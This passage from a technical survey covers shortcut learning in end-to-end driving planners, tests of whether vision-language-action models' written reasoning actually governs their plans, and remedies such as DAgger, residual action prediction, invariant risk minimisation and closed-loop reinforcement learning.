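Cercola and colleagues also report that guidance made the planned distance on 273 real scenes depend on the obstacle's distance instead of the car's speed. The correlation with obstacle distance rose from 0.009 to 0.678, while the correlation with speed fell from 0.645 to 0.177. This is weaker evidence of a fault than it may seem, because most of the obstacles were cars parked at the kerb and none required braking, so a good planner would have had little reason to respond to them. The guidance is also designed to make the planned distance depend on obstacle distance.

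The researchers then replaced the exact position with estimates from the model's own representation of the images. A readout based on averages and other summaries of the image features reduced intrusion at the new sites from 65.0% to 28.6%. A readout that kept more information about where things were in the image reduced it to 11.7%, without shortening plans for the matching empty roads. This is strong evidence that the representation contains much of what the planner needs to stop, at least in CARLA.

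The automatic version didn't work in AlpaSim, where the readout could not reliably distinguish stopped vehicles from moving ones. A system that brakes for every vehicle ahead would be of little use in traffic. Another possible repair is to retrain the planner to respond to the right evidence.

Using the model's written reasoning as an additional trigger raised the share of hazards detected on a separate set of scenes from 71% to 87%, but it also raised false alarms from 11% to 18%. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) erases the object that the reasoning names to examine whether the reasoning affects the plan without this added trigger.

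## Checking whether a model's stated reasons govern its driving

Before each plan, Alpamayo 1.5 writes a short reason, for example that it will move right because a stopped truck blocks the left of the lane. Developers train vision-language-action models to do this partly because they hope that spelling out a decision helps in rare situations, where the model has few recordings to imitate, and partly so that engineers and the public can see why the car acted. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its plan. Suppose the model changes lanes and cites a fallen tree blocking its lane. If that reason is faithful, the car should stay in its lane in the same scene without the tree.

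### How a correct reason can accompany a shortcut

In some designs, the text and the plan are separate outputs from the same image features. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, points out that the text may explain the action only after the fact. In other designs, including Alpamayo's, the planner takes the text, camera images and ego history as input. From the whole input x, the model generates reasoning z with probability p(z | x), then chooses a plan a with probability p(a | z, x). Because the second step also depends on x, the network can learn to plan from ego history alone and ignore z. Imitation training doesn't discourage this because the training examples always pair the right reason with the right path.

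*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested models that receive the car's motion as text. When the researchers added a small sideways error to that text, the reasoning remained correct but the plan veered off dangerously. The same kind of error made the models plan a sideways swerve for a stationary car.

Even a planner that uses its reasoning must supply details that the text leaves out. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (Cho, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows two traffic situations that call for the same written reason but different speeds. Using the speed suited to one situation in the other can cause a collision, although the reason is correct in both. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which inserts hazards into the car's path, also found that two NVIDIA models, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, recognised a pedestrian standing in the lane at similar rates, 60% and 56%. A tester who read only the text would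 have rated them about equal, but by the last half-second of the plan, Alpamayo 1.5 had cut its speed by an average of 13.0 km/h and Alpamayo 2 by only 7.7 km/h.

### Replacing the written reasoning

A tester can check whether the plan depends on the text by replacing z with a different text z′, keeping x the same and seeing whether the plan changes. This measures p(a | do(z = z′), x). *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* reports such a test on four models. One edit changed the written decision from nudging left past a truck on the right to nudging right past a truck on the left. In other edits, the researchers deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless characters or used decisions from other scenes.

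A model may react to any change in wording, so they subtracted its reaction to a paraphrase:

effect = distance the plan moves after the edit − distance it moves after a paraphrase.

If a reversed decision moves the plan by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is 0.6 metres. The table gives the average effects in metres, with the change from blanking the cameras for comparison. DriveLM uses nuScenes recordings, and PhysicalAI-AV is NVIDIA's own collection.

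| Model and recordings | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
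| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more when their text was removed than when it gave a different decision. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) took reasoning that had accompanied braking and inserted it throughout another of ORION's simulated drives. This shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. Shuffling the words shortened it by almost as much, 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by about twice as much. Of the three models tested, ORION's text agreed best with its driving, so a tester who checked only for agreement would have chosen ORION, even though the meaning of its text affected its plan least.

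Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to meaning. Editing its reasoning changed its plans by at most 19.5% as much as blanking the cameras did, which the researchers regard as weak coupling. This comparison may be too strict, because blank images are themselves disruptive, and a careful planner should rely on its cameras over a sentence that contradicts them. In the CARLA simulator, Nguyen and colleagues replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning on an empty road with reasons to brake for a car. After 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20.1 metres less than it did with its own reasoning. Reinserting the model's own text left its plans unchanged, so the editing procedure didn't cause the braking. Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of the effect as an upper limit, because Alpamayo was trained on real images and may perceive simulated ones less accurately.

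### Removing the object that the reason names

A tester can also erase the object that the model gives as its reason, rerun the model, and compare the new text and plan with the originals. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* applies this test to 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. The researchers located each object with a detector, corrected its outline by hand, and erased it from every frame and camera view, along with its shadow and reflections.

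The new reasoning never cited the erased object as present or relevant, but the plan didn't always follow it. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, its stated reasoning changed to nudging left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path hardly changed. The study describes such cases without counting them.

The researchers counted how often unedited reasoning matched the plan. When AutoVLA wrote that it would go left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as a coin toss would. Alpamayo's plan therefore depends more on the meaning of its text than AutoVLA's does, but its text describes its direction less accurately. The comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo, because a car that moves slightly left on a road bending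 right can still end up on the right. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended a median of 7 metres apart, which suggests that many were turns at junctions.

### CausalDriveBench

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested in *CausalDriveBench* whether models can tell which objects matter. They sorted the objects in nuScenes scenes by their effect on the car. Suppose the car is crossing a junction on a green light, with a pedestrian beside the crossing and a van parked off to the right. The light is active, because removing it during the last two seconds would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. The pedestrian is dormant, because they don't affect the car yet but could do so with one movement in the next half-second. The van is a distractor, because it has no plausible way of affecting the car's current behaviour.

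The benchmark has 7,285 questions, most of them yes-or-no, such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. It also has 1,000 counterfactual trajectories, which are reference paths for scenes altered in this way. Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general vision-language models. The general model Cosmos-Reason-2 had the highest accuracy, at 70.6%, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Four of the 13 models scored below chance, including Alpamayo 1.5 at 36.9%. Some low scores may reflect the answer format, because the scoring program counted answers it couldn't parse as wrong.

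Across the 13 models, question accuracy had a correlation of −0.1 with displacement error on the unaltered scenes, so models that answered more accurately didn't plan noticeably better. But with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. A comparison across models also can't show whether any one model's plan follows its own reasoning.

In the altered scenes, many plans either stayed the same or changed too much. ORION's path was almost identical to its original in 98.7% of cases, while Impromptu-VLA's average error rose from 1.27 metres on the unaltered scenes to 5.69 metres when the question changed the present situation. WiseAD did best, with a suitable change in 48.7% of cases. But only the text described the alterations, and the images still showed the original scenes. A planner that continues through a light that is green in the images but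 hypothetically red in the text may be relying on the images.

#### Reference paths made with a language model

No human drove the altered scenes, so Chembu and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, choose each reference path point by point. Software checked the points for collisions, lane position and physical feasibility, and a final audit rejected 177 of 1,177 paths. These checks can show that a path is possible, but not that a good driver would choose it.

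They also limited speed changes to 1.5 metres per second every half-second, which is gentler than an emergency stop. A car braking at that limit from 10 metres per second is still moving after three seconds and has covered 16.5 metres. A car braking twice as hard stops after 8.3 metres, so the benchmark could assign a large error to the safer response.

The questions seem more reliable. People corrected 46% of the language model's 3,189 usable scene descriptions, most often because the model had treated an irrelevant object as a cause. A later check of 365 questions found three wrong answers.

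#### The disagreement over Alpamayo 1.5

Chembu and colleagues also replaced the written reasoning, but in only one scene, where the car was accelerating through a green light. They tried five replacements, including an emergency stop for a red light and turns in either direction. Alpamayo 1.5's path didn't change measurably, even with the cameras and ego history hidden. OpenREAD's path also stayed the same when the cameras were available, but it began to follow the replacements when they were hidden, and followed them clearly when ego history was hidden too.

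They conclude that Alpamayo's planning part never reads the reasoning. The effects on 349 recorded events and in the CARLA drives make that hard to accept. In the test with the cameras and ego history hidden, the text was almost all the model had left, so the lack of any response might even mean that the replacement text never reached the planning part. OpenREAD's behaviour suggests that some of the disagreement may arise because text has more influence when the view contains little information. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that Alpamayo's text has less influence when an obstacle is visually prominent.

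### Reasoning that changes decisions for the wrong reasons

A swap test may show that the text affects the model's choice without showing that it directs the model to the right causes. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* trained five vision-language models on accident videos to choose whether to stop, slow down or keep speed. One version of each model first wrote how removing the accident's cause would have prevented it, while the other skipped this counterfactual step.

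The extra step made most of the models more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly chose to stop in 45.7% of the cases that called for it, up from 21.7%, but correctly kept its speed in 45.1% of cases, down from 59.3%. On ordinary videos with no accident, it chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, up from 25%. Further training by trial and error didn't remove the difference.

To see whether the caution came from noticing hazards, the researchers hid parts of the video. With the counterfactual step, Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision in 52.4% of cases when they hid the cause of the accident, 54.6% when they hid an irrelevant object and 51.9% when they hid background. Human viewers changed their decisions mostly when the cause was hidden. These results are a good reason to test erasing irrelevant objects as well as the ones a model names in its reasons. The object-removal test on Alpamayo and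 AutoVLA had no such comparison, so it can't show whether their plans would have changed just as much if an irrelevant object had been removed instead.

A model can also score better on a test by driving more cautiously, without reasoning any better. On a nuScenes-based dataset, counterfactual training cut the share of plans that moved at least 0.3 metres sideways from 8.9% to 3.1%. Most nuScenes drives go straight, so the researchers suggest that planning fewer sideways moves may account for some of the gains that earlier work attributed to counterfactual reasoning.

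### Training for a tighter link

Training a model to write reasons may improve its driving even if the finished planner ignores them. Learning to name a pedestrian could improve the image features that the planner also uses. The evidence that the text itself helps is weak. Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, on 200 samples. The later version often planned better even when its reasoning had not improved or had become worse.

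Newer methods reward agreement between the text and the plan. *WorkDrive* (2026), a model for roadworks, earns more reward when its stated manoeuvre matches the curvature of its path. Curvature doesn't show whether the car brakes as stated, and a model can also earn the reward by changing its stated manoeuvre to match a path it would have chosen anyway. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic to check more of the chain, from the scene to its description, the justification, the manoeuvre and the path. Their planner scored 4% higher on faithfulness than one trained with existing alignment methods and was 1.6 times as responsive to rare, artificially edited scenes as a leading model. They acknowledge that a model could pass every check and still compute its plan some other way.

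Two Alpamayo models provide some evidence that training can make a model's driving depend more on its stated reasons. Negating the decision moved Alpamayo-R1's plan by 0.10 metres and that of Alpamayo 1.5, which had further reinforcement learning, by 0.60 metres. But Nguyen and colleagues note that the newer model also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

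Cho and colleagues built a planner, GroundAct, that links its reasoning to its driving. It adds markers to its reasoning that point to its internal records of particular objects, and a correction step adjusts the path using only those objects. On 512 high-risk samples, removing the markers raised the collision rate by 4.5 percentage points, and pointing them at similar but harmless objects raised it by 3.2 points, so the marked objects do affect the plan. But always choosing the object with the highest predicted risk raised the rate by only 1.3 points, and Cho and colleagues don't claim that reasoning chooses objects more safely than this rule. The correction also made 2.2% of safe plans unsafe.

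A tighter link between text and driving also lets mistakes in the text affect the driving. On an empty suburban route in CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there and failed to finish in all four attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced its reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) shows the same model following its own text and making a lane change that the scene didn't allow. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking the text against the plan while the car drives, but a check for agreement alone would miss that error because the text and the plan contained the same mistake.

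## Training the model to depend on causes

The easiest remedies for a shortcut use only the recordings the builder already has, and change either the network's inputs or its training objective. If a cue and a cause always appear together in the recordings, the builder needs new information, such as an expert's answers or results from letting the model drive in a simulator.

### Hiding the car's own history

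A planner that sees only the current camera frame can hardly copy its last action, because one frame shows little about how the car has been moving. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured how much this restriction hurts driving. They trained networks on 100 hours of driving in CARLA, without the car's speed as an input, and counted the test drives that each network finished in time without a collision. The table gives average counts in dense traffic over three training runs.

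| Training method | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 13.1 | 2.0 |
| Current frame and six past frames | 34.1 | 15.3 |
| Past frames hidden at random | 35.6 | 11.3 |
| Previous action removed by an adversary | 31.2 | 8.3 |
| Extra weight where the action changes | 41.9 | 16.3 |
| Residual action prediction | 52.0 | 25.7 |
| DAgger, with 150,000 expert queries | 42.7 | 12.0 |

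The network with the six past frames had more than twice as many successful drives as the one without them, even though it often stopped for an obstacle and never set off again. Past frames show how fast other road users are moving, and where someone now hidden behind a van was a moment ago. In this experiment they were also the only source of information about the car's own speed, so a planner with a speed input would probably lose less without them. But that planner could still use speed as a shortcut, since the cars that stalled in Codevilla and colleagues' experiments had learned to stay put from speed alone.

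History dropout is a compromise that hides the history in a random share of training examples. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale at Waymo used it to hide the car's past positions when training ChauffeurNet, a planner they published in 2018. When Chuang and colleagues hid past camera frames with probability one half, the result in the training town hardly changed. If each of six frames is hidden independently, all six are hidden in only one example in 64, and any frame that remains can reveal how the car was moving.

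Wen and colleagues found that dropout did worse than ordinary cloning with history in five of six simulated robot tasks. De Haan and colleagues found that it helped in MountainCar and Hopper, where the input was a short list of numbers with a separate place for the previous action. Dropout therefore seems better suited to a separate ego-history input than to a stack of images.

### Moving the car off the recorded path

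ChauffeurNet's other change was to add examples of recovery to the training data. The researchers took a recorded drive, shifted the car away from its real position at one point, and fitted a smooth path from there back to the recorded route. If the driver was in the middle of the lane, the new example might start half a metre to the left and show the car returning to the middle over the next few seconds. Continuing in the same direction would be wrong in these examples, so they also discourage the model from copying its past motion.

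ChauffeurNet received a drawn overhead view of the road, which the researchers could redraw from the shifted position. A planner that uses cameras needs new images of the view from that position, which no camera recorded. The builder should also score the model only on its return to the route, or it will learn to swerve off it as well.

Path perturbation covers only the errors that the builder anticipates. For example, training on sideways shifts doesn't teach a model to set off when a light turns green. Perturbation also doesn't reliably prevent copying. Wang and colleagues trained networks to drive in Grand Theft Auto on data with regular disturbances, and the networks with history still drove only about half as far between interventions as those without it.

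### Separating the scene from the car's motion

VAD mixes the car's ego status, such as its speed and acceleration, into its features while it is still building an overhead map of the scene. AdaptiveAD, published by Tang and colleagues in November 2025, instead uses two branches. One builds the map and proposes a plan without ego status, and the other proposes a plan using it. A final stage combines the two plans according to the scene.

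Removing ego status from the map blurred moving objects, because the network had trouble lining up successive frames without the car's motion. On nuScenes, splitting the branches raised displacement error from 0.57 to 0.62 metres, although the collision rate fell from 0.22% to 0.15%. Tang and colleagues then trained the scene branch to imitate the sharper map from the other branch, which brought the figures to 0.58 metres and 0.08%. This training could pass ego status back into the scene branch. They argue from the design that any such leak is negligible, but testing whether a probe can predict the car's speed from the scene branch would be a more direct check.

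The finished AdaptiveAD model still depends heavily on speed. Setting the speed input to zero raised its error from 0.47 to 4.08 metres and VAD's from 0.61 to 5.54, about a ninefold increase for both. Any planner that needs speed as an input would do worse under this change, so a false speed of 100 metres per second is a useful second test. With that input, AdaptiveAD's error rose to 5.06 metres and VAD's to 14.93. In closed-loop testing on Bench2Drive, AdaptiveAD scored 49.47 and VAD 44.35, a difference about as large as the usual variation between runs.

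### Removing the previous action from the features

Wen and colleagues kept the observation history in the input but tried to remove information about the previous action, which the model would otherwise copy, from the network's internal features. An encoder turns the observations into a compact set of features, and a decoder predicts the expert's current action from them. A third network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from the same features, while the encoder learns to produce features that make this prediction fail.

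Removing everything about the previous action would also remove most of what the decoder needs, since the two actions are usually alike. Wen and colleagues therefore gave the adversary the current action as well. If the car is braking now, the adversary can already guess that it was braking a moment ago, and the encoder pays no penalty for features that reveal it. The penalty applies only to what the features reveal beyond that. The encoder and decoder minimise

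error on the current action − α × adversary's error on the previous action + λ × information penalty,

where the information penalty discourages the encoder from passing on detail that the decoder doesn't need, and α and λ set the strength of each term.

In Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, average reward rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. A two-legged walking robot improved from 592 to 1,296, but a humanoid improved only from 565 to 671, far below its expert's 4,963. These tasks used joint positions as inputs. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement with image inputs was not yet significant. In the CARLA comparison, the method did slightly worse than ordinary cloning with history.

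The Hopper experiment also shows why held-out error is a poor guide to whether a remedy has worked. Choosing the model with the lowest held-out error would have selected the copycat trained by ordinary cloning. A version trained with the adversary but no information penalty had about ten times the held-out error of ordinary cloning (0.00948 against 0.00089), yet earned more than twice the reward.

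### Predicting the change in the action

Residual action prediction, the method that Chuang and colleagues proposed, did best in their comparison. A memory network looks at the whole history and learns to predict only the change in the expert's action,

rₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁.

The memory network predicts the change in the driver's action from one step to the next. If the driver holds the throttle at 0.4, the change is zero, and knowing the previous value helps little in predicting it. The network therefore has to learn to detect what made the driver act differently. A separate policy network then predicts the full action from the current frame and the memory network's features. During training, the policy network's errors don't adjust the memory network, because it would then learn to pass on the previous action.

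Chuang and colleagues tested for copying by replacing all past frames with copies of the current one, so that a moving car appeared to be standing still. Ordinary cloning with history switched from driving to stopping in 40.88% of cases, and residual prediction in 16.18%. A model that takes no past frames as input would score 0% and could still drive badly, as the single-frame network did, so a low rate is weak evidence of good driving without a closed-loop result.

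It is less clear why the model improved. When Chuang and colleagues trained the memory network to predict the previous action, which should have encouraged copying, the complete model still finished 47.0 drives in the training town. Much of the gain from 34.1 to 52.0 drives may therefore come from keeping the networks separate.

A simpler change is to give extra weight to frames where the expert's action changes quickly. In the earlier log of 1,000 frames, the rule that repeats the last action makes ten mistakes, an error of 1%. If those ten frames count 50 times as much as the others, the total weight is 990 + 500 = 1,490 and the rule's error rises to 500/1,490, or 34%. In CARLA, this kind of weighting raised the number of successful drives from 34.1 to 41.9 and lowered the rate of false stops to 22.96%. It needs no new network, so it is a sensible first attempt, but it also gives extra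 weight to twitches of the driver's foot.

### Using the driver's gaze

For cues in the scene, the builder may be able to use a record of where the driver looked. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, tracked people's eyes while they drove in CARLA. They marked a soft spot around each gaze point, with fainter spots for the moments before and after. Training then encouraged the network's image features to be most active in the same places:

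loss = error on the action + λ × squared difference between the activity map and the gaze map.

The car doesn't need an eye tracker after training. In CARLA, the method trained on 71 minutes of recorded driving improved on behaviour cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on unseen ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained only one network per method there, so differences of this size could be due to chance. Their evidence from 15 Atari games is stronger because they trained eight networks for each method and game. The average gain was 13.0% on the ordinary games and 27.1% when the screen also showed the previous action.

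The method assumes that spurious cues don't affect where the driver looks, although Banayeeanzade and colleagues accept that expert drivers get distracted. Gaze also can't separate a pedestrian from the pushchair they are holding. Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not design the method for the copycat problem, in which the misleading information is in the sequence of frames rather than in one part of the image.

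### Backdoor adjustment inside a planner

CausalVAD tries to apply the adjustment from the wiper example to contexts that nobody has labelled. Its general form is

P(plan | do(scene)) = Σ_z P(plan | scene, z) × P(z),

where z is a context, such as rain or a busy junction, and the sum runs over all contexts. Ordinary training in effect weights each context by how often it accompanies the scene in question, not by how common it is overall.

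To find the contexts, Tang and colleagues ran a trained VAD over all the training data and grouped its internal vectors into clusters: ten for objects, three for the map and six for the behaviour of other road users. They then trained a new model from scratch. Wherever this model classifies an object or combines information about traffic and the map, it estimates the part of each vector that the clusters can account for and subtracts some of it.

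On nuScenes, the displacement error was 0.54 metres, compared with 0.74 for the small version of VAD, and the collision rate fell from 0.44% to 0.11%. The error on turns, which are rare in the data, fell from 1.07 to 0.69 metres. The closed-loop gain was modest, with a Bench2Drive driving score of 49.83 against 42.73 and a success rate of 19.42% against 14.18%. Setting the speed to zero still increased the error about ninefold, to 4.80 metres, much as it did for VAD. (The supplement describes this VAD as having no ego-status input, which is hard to reconcile with its strong reaction to a false speed.)

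Tang and colleagues call their method an approximation of backdoor adjustment and do not claim to prove that it isolates causes. There are two reasons for caution. First, the adjusted prediction in their derivation keeps the context's average contribution, but the method subtracts an estimate of it. Second, the clusters may represent causes. Tang and colleagues chose ten object clusters because nuScenes has ten object types, so one cluster might stand for "pedestrian". Retraining with random vectors in place of the clusters would show how much of the improvement depends on them.

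### Training across places and groups

If the recordings have labels for city, weather or road type, training can look for a rule that works under all of them. Invariant risk minimisation divides the data into environments and looks for a representation Φ of the input that allows one predictor w to be the best in every environment:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), provided that w also minimises Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) in each environment e,

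where Rₑ is the average error in environment e and w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w. Suppose a certain chain of shops stands beside 99% of the stops in one city and 60% in another, while a stop sign predicts stopping equally well in both. The best way to use the shopfront differs between the cities, so a representation that includes it breaks the condition. The stop sign can stay.

Worst-group training minimises the error in whichever group has the highest error:

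minimise over θ the largest R_g(θ) among all groups g,

where θ stands for the network's weights. Take the 1,000 scenes with rain and wipers again, but suppose for simplicity that drivers always slow down in rain and never otherwise. A model that follows the wipers is wrong in the 40 dry scenes with the wipers on and the ten rainy scenes with them off. Its average error is 5%, but its error in each of those groups is 100%. Worst-group training would prefer a model with an error of 8% in every group.

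Both methods fail when the spurious correlation is the same throughout the training data. If the shopfront appears at 99% of stops in every city, the best way to use it is the same in every city, so invariant risk minimisation does not penalise using it. If the wipers run in all rainy scenes and no dry ones, the data has no examples of rain without wipers or wipers without rain, the two groups that would expose the shortcut. A model that relies on the wipers then makes no errors in the remaining groups, and adding more cities with the same pattern would not change that.

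A driving model can learn to copy the last action, which is nearly always right in any city and any weather. Dividing the training data by place or weather therefore doesn't remove this shortcut. Dividing it by whether the driver's action has just changed would work better, because copying is wrong in every frame where the action changed. But these frames are few, and a large network may memorise them.

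Training for invariance can also remove a model's dependence on a real cause. If one city allows right turns on red and another bans them, the correct response to a red light differs between the two, and the method may discard information about the light unless the model's input also indicates which rule applies.

### Searching over candidate causes

de Haan and colleagues treat the choice of inputs as a search. They divide the observation X into n separate factors and use a list G of ones and zeros to mark which of them the model may use. With a pedestrian, the car's speed and the brake light as factors, G = (1, 1, 0) hides the light. A single network f learns to act under every list:

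action = f(X ⊙ G, G),

where X ⊙ G sets the excluded factors to zero. Each training step uses random lists, so the finished network contains a policy for each of the 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. History dropout stops at this point and drives with every factor switched on. The search goes on to choose a list, and it can do so in either of two ways.

If the model can drive in a simulator, the program runs it with different lists of factors and records the total reward for each run. A linear regression estimates how much each factor adds to the reward, and the program then tries the promising lists more often. With 30 factors there are about a billion lists, but the regression estimates only 30 weights and a constant. If an expert is available, the program can instead collect the situations in which the candidate policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do, and keep the list whose policy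 best predicts the answers.

In MountainCar and Hopper, a few tens of simulated runs were enough to identify the true causes, and the resulting policies performed nearly as well as those trained without the misleading input. In Pong, the search kept the ball and paddles and rejected the digit that showed the previous action. Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games.

The search for causes needs input that is already split into separate factors, and a camera image is not. De Haan and colleagues used another network to split game screens into 30 or 50 factors. When they deliberately mixed the three MountainCar inputs, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Wen and colleagues later tried the method on robot tasks with no deliberately added spurious cue. In Hopper, its reward was 145, half that of ordinary behavioral cloning with past observations.

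A more basic limit for driving is that the list can only keep or remove a factor. Good driving depends on speed, but speed is also a clue to the last action, so neither keeping nor removing it is right.

### Asking the expert about the model's own mistakes

DAgger, the method of Ross and colleagues, collects the examples that expert recordings lack:

1. Train the model on the expert's recordings.
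2. Let the model drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train again.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the version that drives best.

Suppose the model has stopped at a red light and stays there after the light turns green. Its last action was to brake, but the expert labels the correct action as "go". Each example like this makes copying the last action a less accurate way to predict the expert's label, and also teaches the model how to recover from its own errors.

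The benefit of querying the expert depends heavily on the number of queries. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, a two-legged robot earned a reward of 592 with ordinary cloning, 701 with 100 queries and 2,170 with 1,000 queries, compared with the expert's 2,428. De Haan and colleagues found that DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to match their causal search.

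In CARLA, DAgger did not match residual prediction even with 150,000 queries, while residual prediction used none. DAgger raised the number of successful drives in the training town from 34.1 to 42.7. In the new town the number fell from 15.3 to 12.0, a drop within the variation between training runs. A program that knew the position and speed of every road user answered the queries. Human drivers would find this harder, because they would have to say how they would steer a car that isn't responding to them. Some of the situations would also be too dangerous to create on a road.

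DAgger corrects a model's reliance only on cues that the model's own driving disturbs. If a shopfront stands beside every stop sign in the area, it will still be there when the model drives past, and the expert's labels will still be consistent with stopping for the shopfront.

### Learning from the results of driving

Closed-loop reinforcement learning rewards the model for the results of its actions instead of training it to copy an expert. A car that never sets off gets a low reward for progress, even if each of its actions resembles the one before. NVIDIA's AlpaGym is a tool for this type of training.

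Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-2*, began with a network trained on about 50,000 hours of human driving, which proposes several paths. A second network scores the paths and chooses one. To train the second network, they let the pair drive several times from the same starting point. The safety reward depends on the most dangerous moment of a drive:

r = the smallest value of (Tₜ − T_max) during the drive,

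where Tₜ is the number of seconds until the car would hit something, up to a limit of T_max. The training program then compares each drive with the others in its group:

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.

If the limit is 3 seconds, a drive that comes within 1 second of a collision gets a reward of −2. Four drives with rewards of −2, −1, −1 and 0 have relative scores of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the choices from the last drive more likely and those from the first less likely. The network that proposes paths also learns from edited versions of its own paths, in which the car slows down before a danger or speeds up when it has fallen behind.

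On 512 scenes chosen for their danger, Gao and colleagues' planner had a collision rate of 23.4%, compared with 53.3% for ResAD, the imitation-trained planner it was based on. The at-fault collision rate fell from 26.4% to 9.2%. After the scoring network had further training in another simulator, which renders camera images, the planner's collision rate there was 25.0%, compared with 50.9% for ResAD.

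#### Learning the simulator's habits

A model trained in a simulator can learn regularities that exist only there. To save computing time, the main RAD-2 simulator shifts the overhead features from the recording to match the car's new position instead of drawing images. Other road users therefore repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. A driver behind won't brake when the car brakes, so the model may learn that slowing down gets it hit. The shifted features may also contain traces of how far the car has moved from the recorded route, a cue that no real road provides. Low collision rates in the same simulator can't rule out either problem.

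*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated driving to correct a planner's paths without retraining the planner. The method turns, shortens and slightly disturbs the planned paths, then renders what the cameras would have seen. One new network learns from the most successful drives to propose corrections to the planner's path. Another predicts the long-term effect of each corrected path on collisions, speed, lane position and progress, and the car follows the path with the best prediction.

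On 70 scenes of the kind used in training, the combined driving score rose from 31.9 to 67.0 for VAD and from 19.4 to 66.4 for UniAD. A third planner, LTF, improved from 46.7 to 60.0, mainly because it completed 93.1% of the route instead of 65.2%. Its collision-avoidance score fell slightly, from 71.3 to 70.8. A camera-free network had the best collision-avoidance score, 80.2, but covered only 13.4% of the route.

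Lin and colleagues discarded drives that strayed too far from the recording, because the rendered images become unreliable there, so the added networks get little training on large errors. Other traffic again follows its recorded movements. The original planner also keeps whatever shortcuts it had, and the new networks have to override them each time.

### From a diagnosed fault to a remedy

The choice of remedy depends on which test exposed the fault. Each remedy in the table also needs a retest that could reveal its typical side effect.

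| Diagnosed fault | What to try, cheapest first | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| The planner copies its last action from past camera frames | Extra weight on changes of action; residual prediction; DAgger | Replace past frames with the current one, then drive routes with red lights and queues, counting both stalls and crashes |
| The planner relies too much on ego status or past positions | Dropout on that input; separate branches for scene and motion | Give false speeds, then place a stationary obstacle ahead at several true speeds |
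| Small errors grow into large ones | Path perturbation; DAgger; closed-loop training | Start the car from offsets and headings that training did not include |
| The planner reacts to an irrelevant object or part of the scene | Mask it if the driver never needs it; worst-group training if the recordings contain exceptions; driver gaze | Add and remove the object in new scenes, and check that the planner still reacts to pedestrians |
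| A cue and a cause always occur together | Record or simulate each without the other; changes to the objective alone won't help | Test on combinations and places kept out of the new training data |
| The planner detects a hazard but doesn't brake for it | Closed-loop training with a penalty for collisions, with guidance of the frozen planner as a stopgap | Repeat the matched pairs in a simulator not used for training, and count needless braking on the empty roads |

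Recording in new places can supply some of the missing combinations, provided that the cue and the cause really do come apart there.

A retest is weak evidence if it changes the input in the same way training did. A model trained with history dropout has been trained to drive without history, so it should cope when a tester removes the history, but it may still copy its past actions when the history is present. The builder should alter the history instead, for example by making a moving car appear stationary. The builder should also train each version several times, since changing only the random seed can produce a model that crashes instead of one that stalls.

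## Measuring and reducing the drop in unfamiliar places and conditions

A planner can pass every retest on familiar streets and still fail in a new city, in snow or at an unfamiliar type of obstacle. A shift test measures how much worse the planner drives when one of these conditions changes.

### Building a shift test

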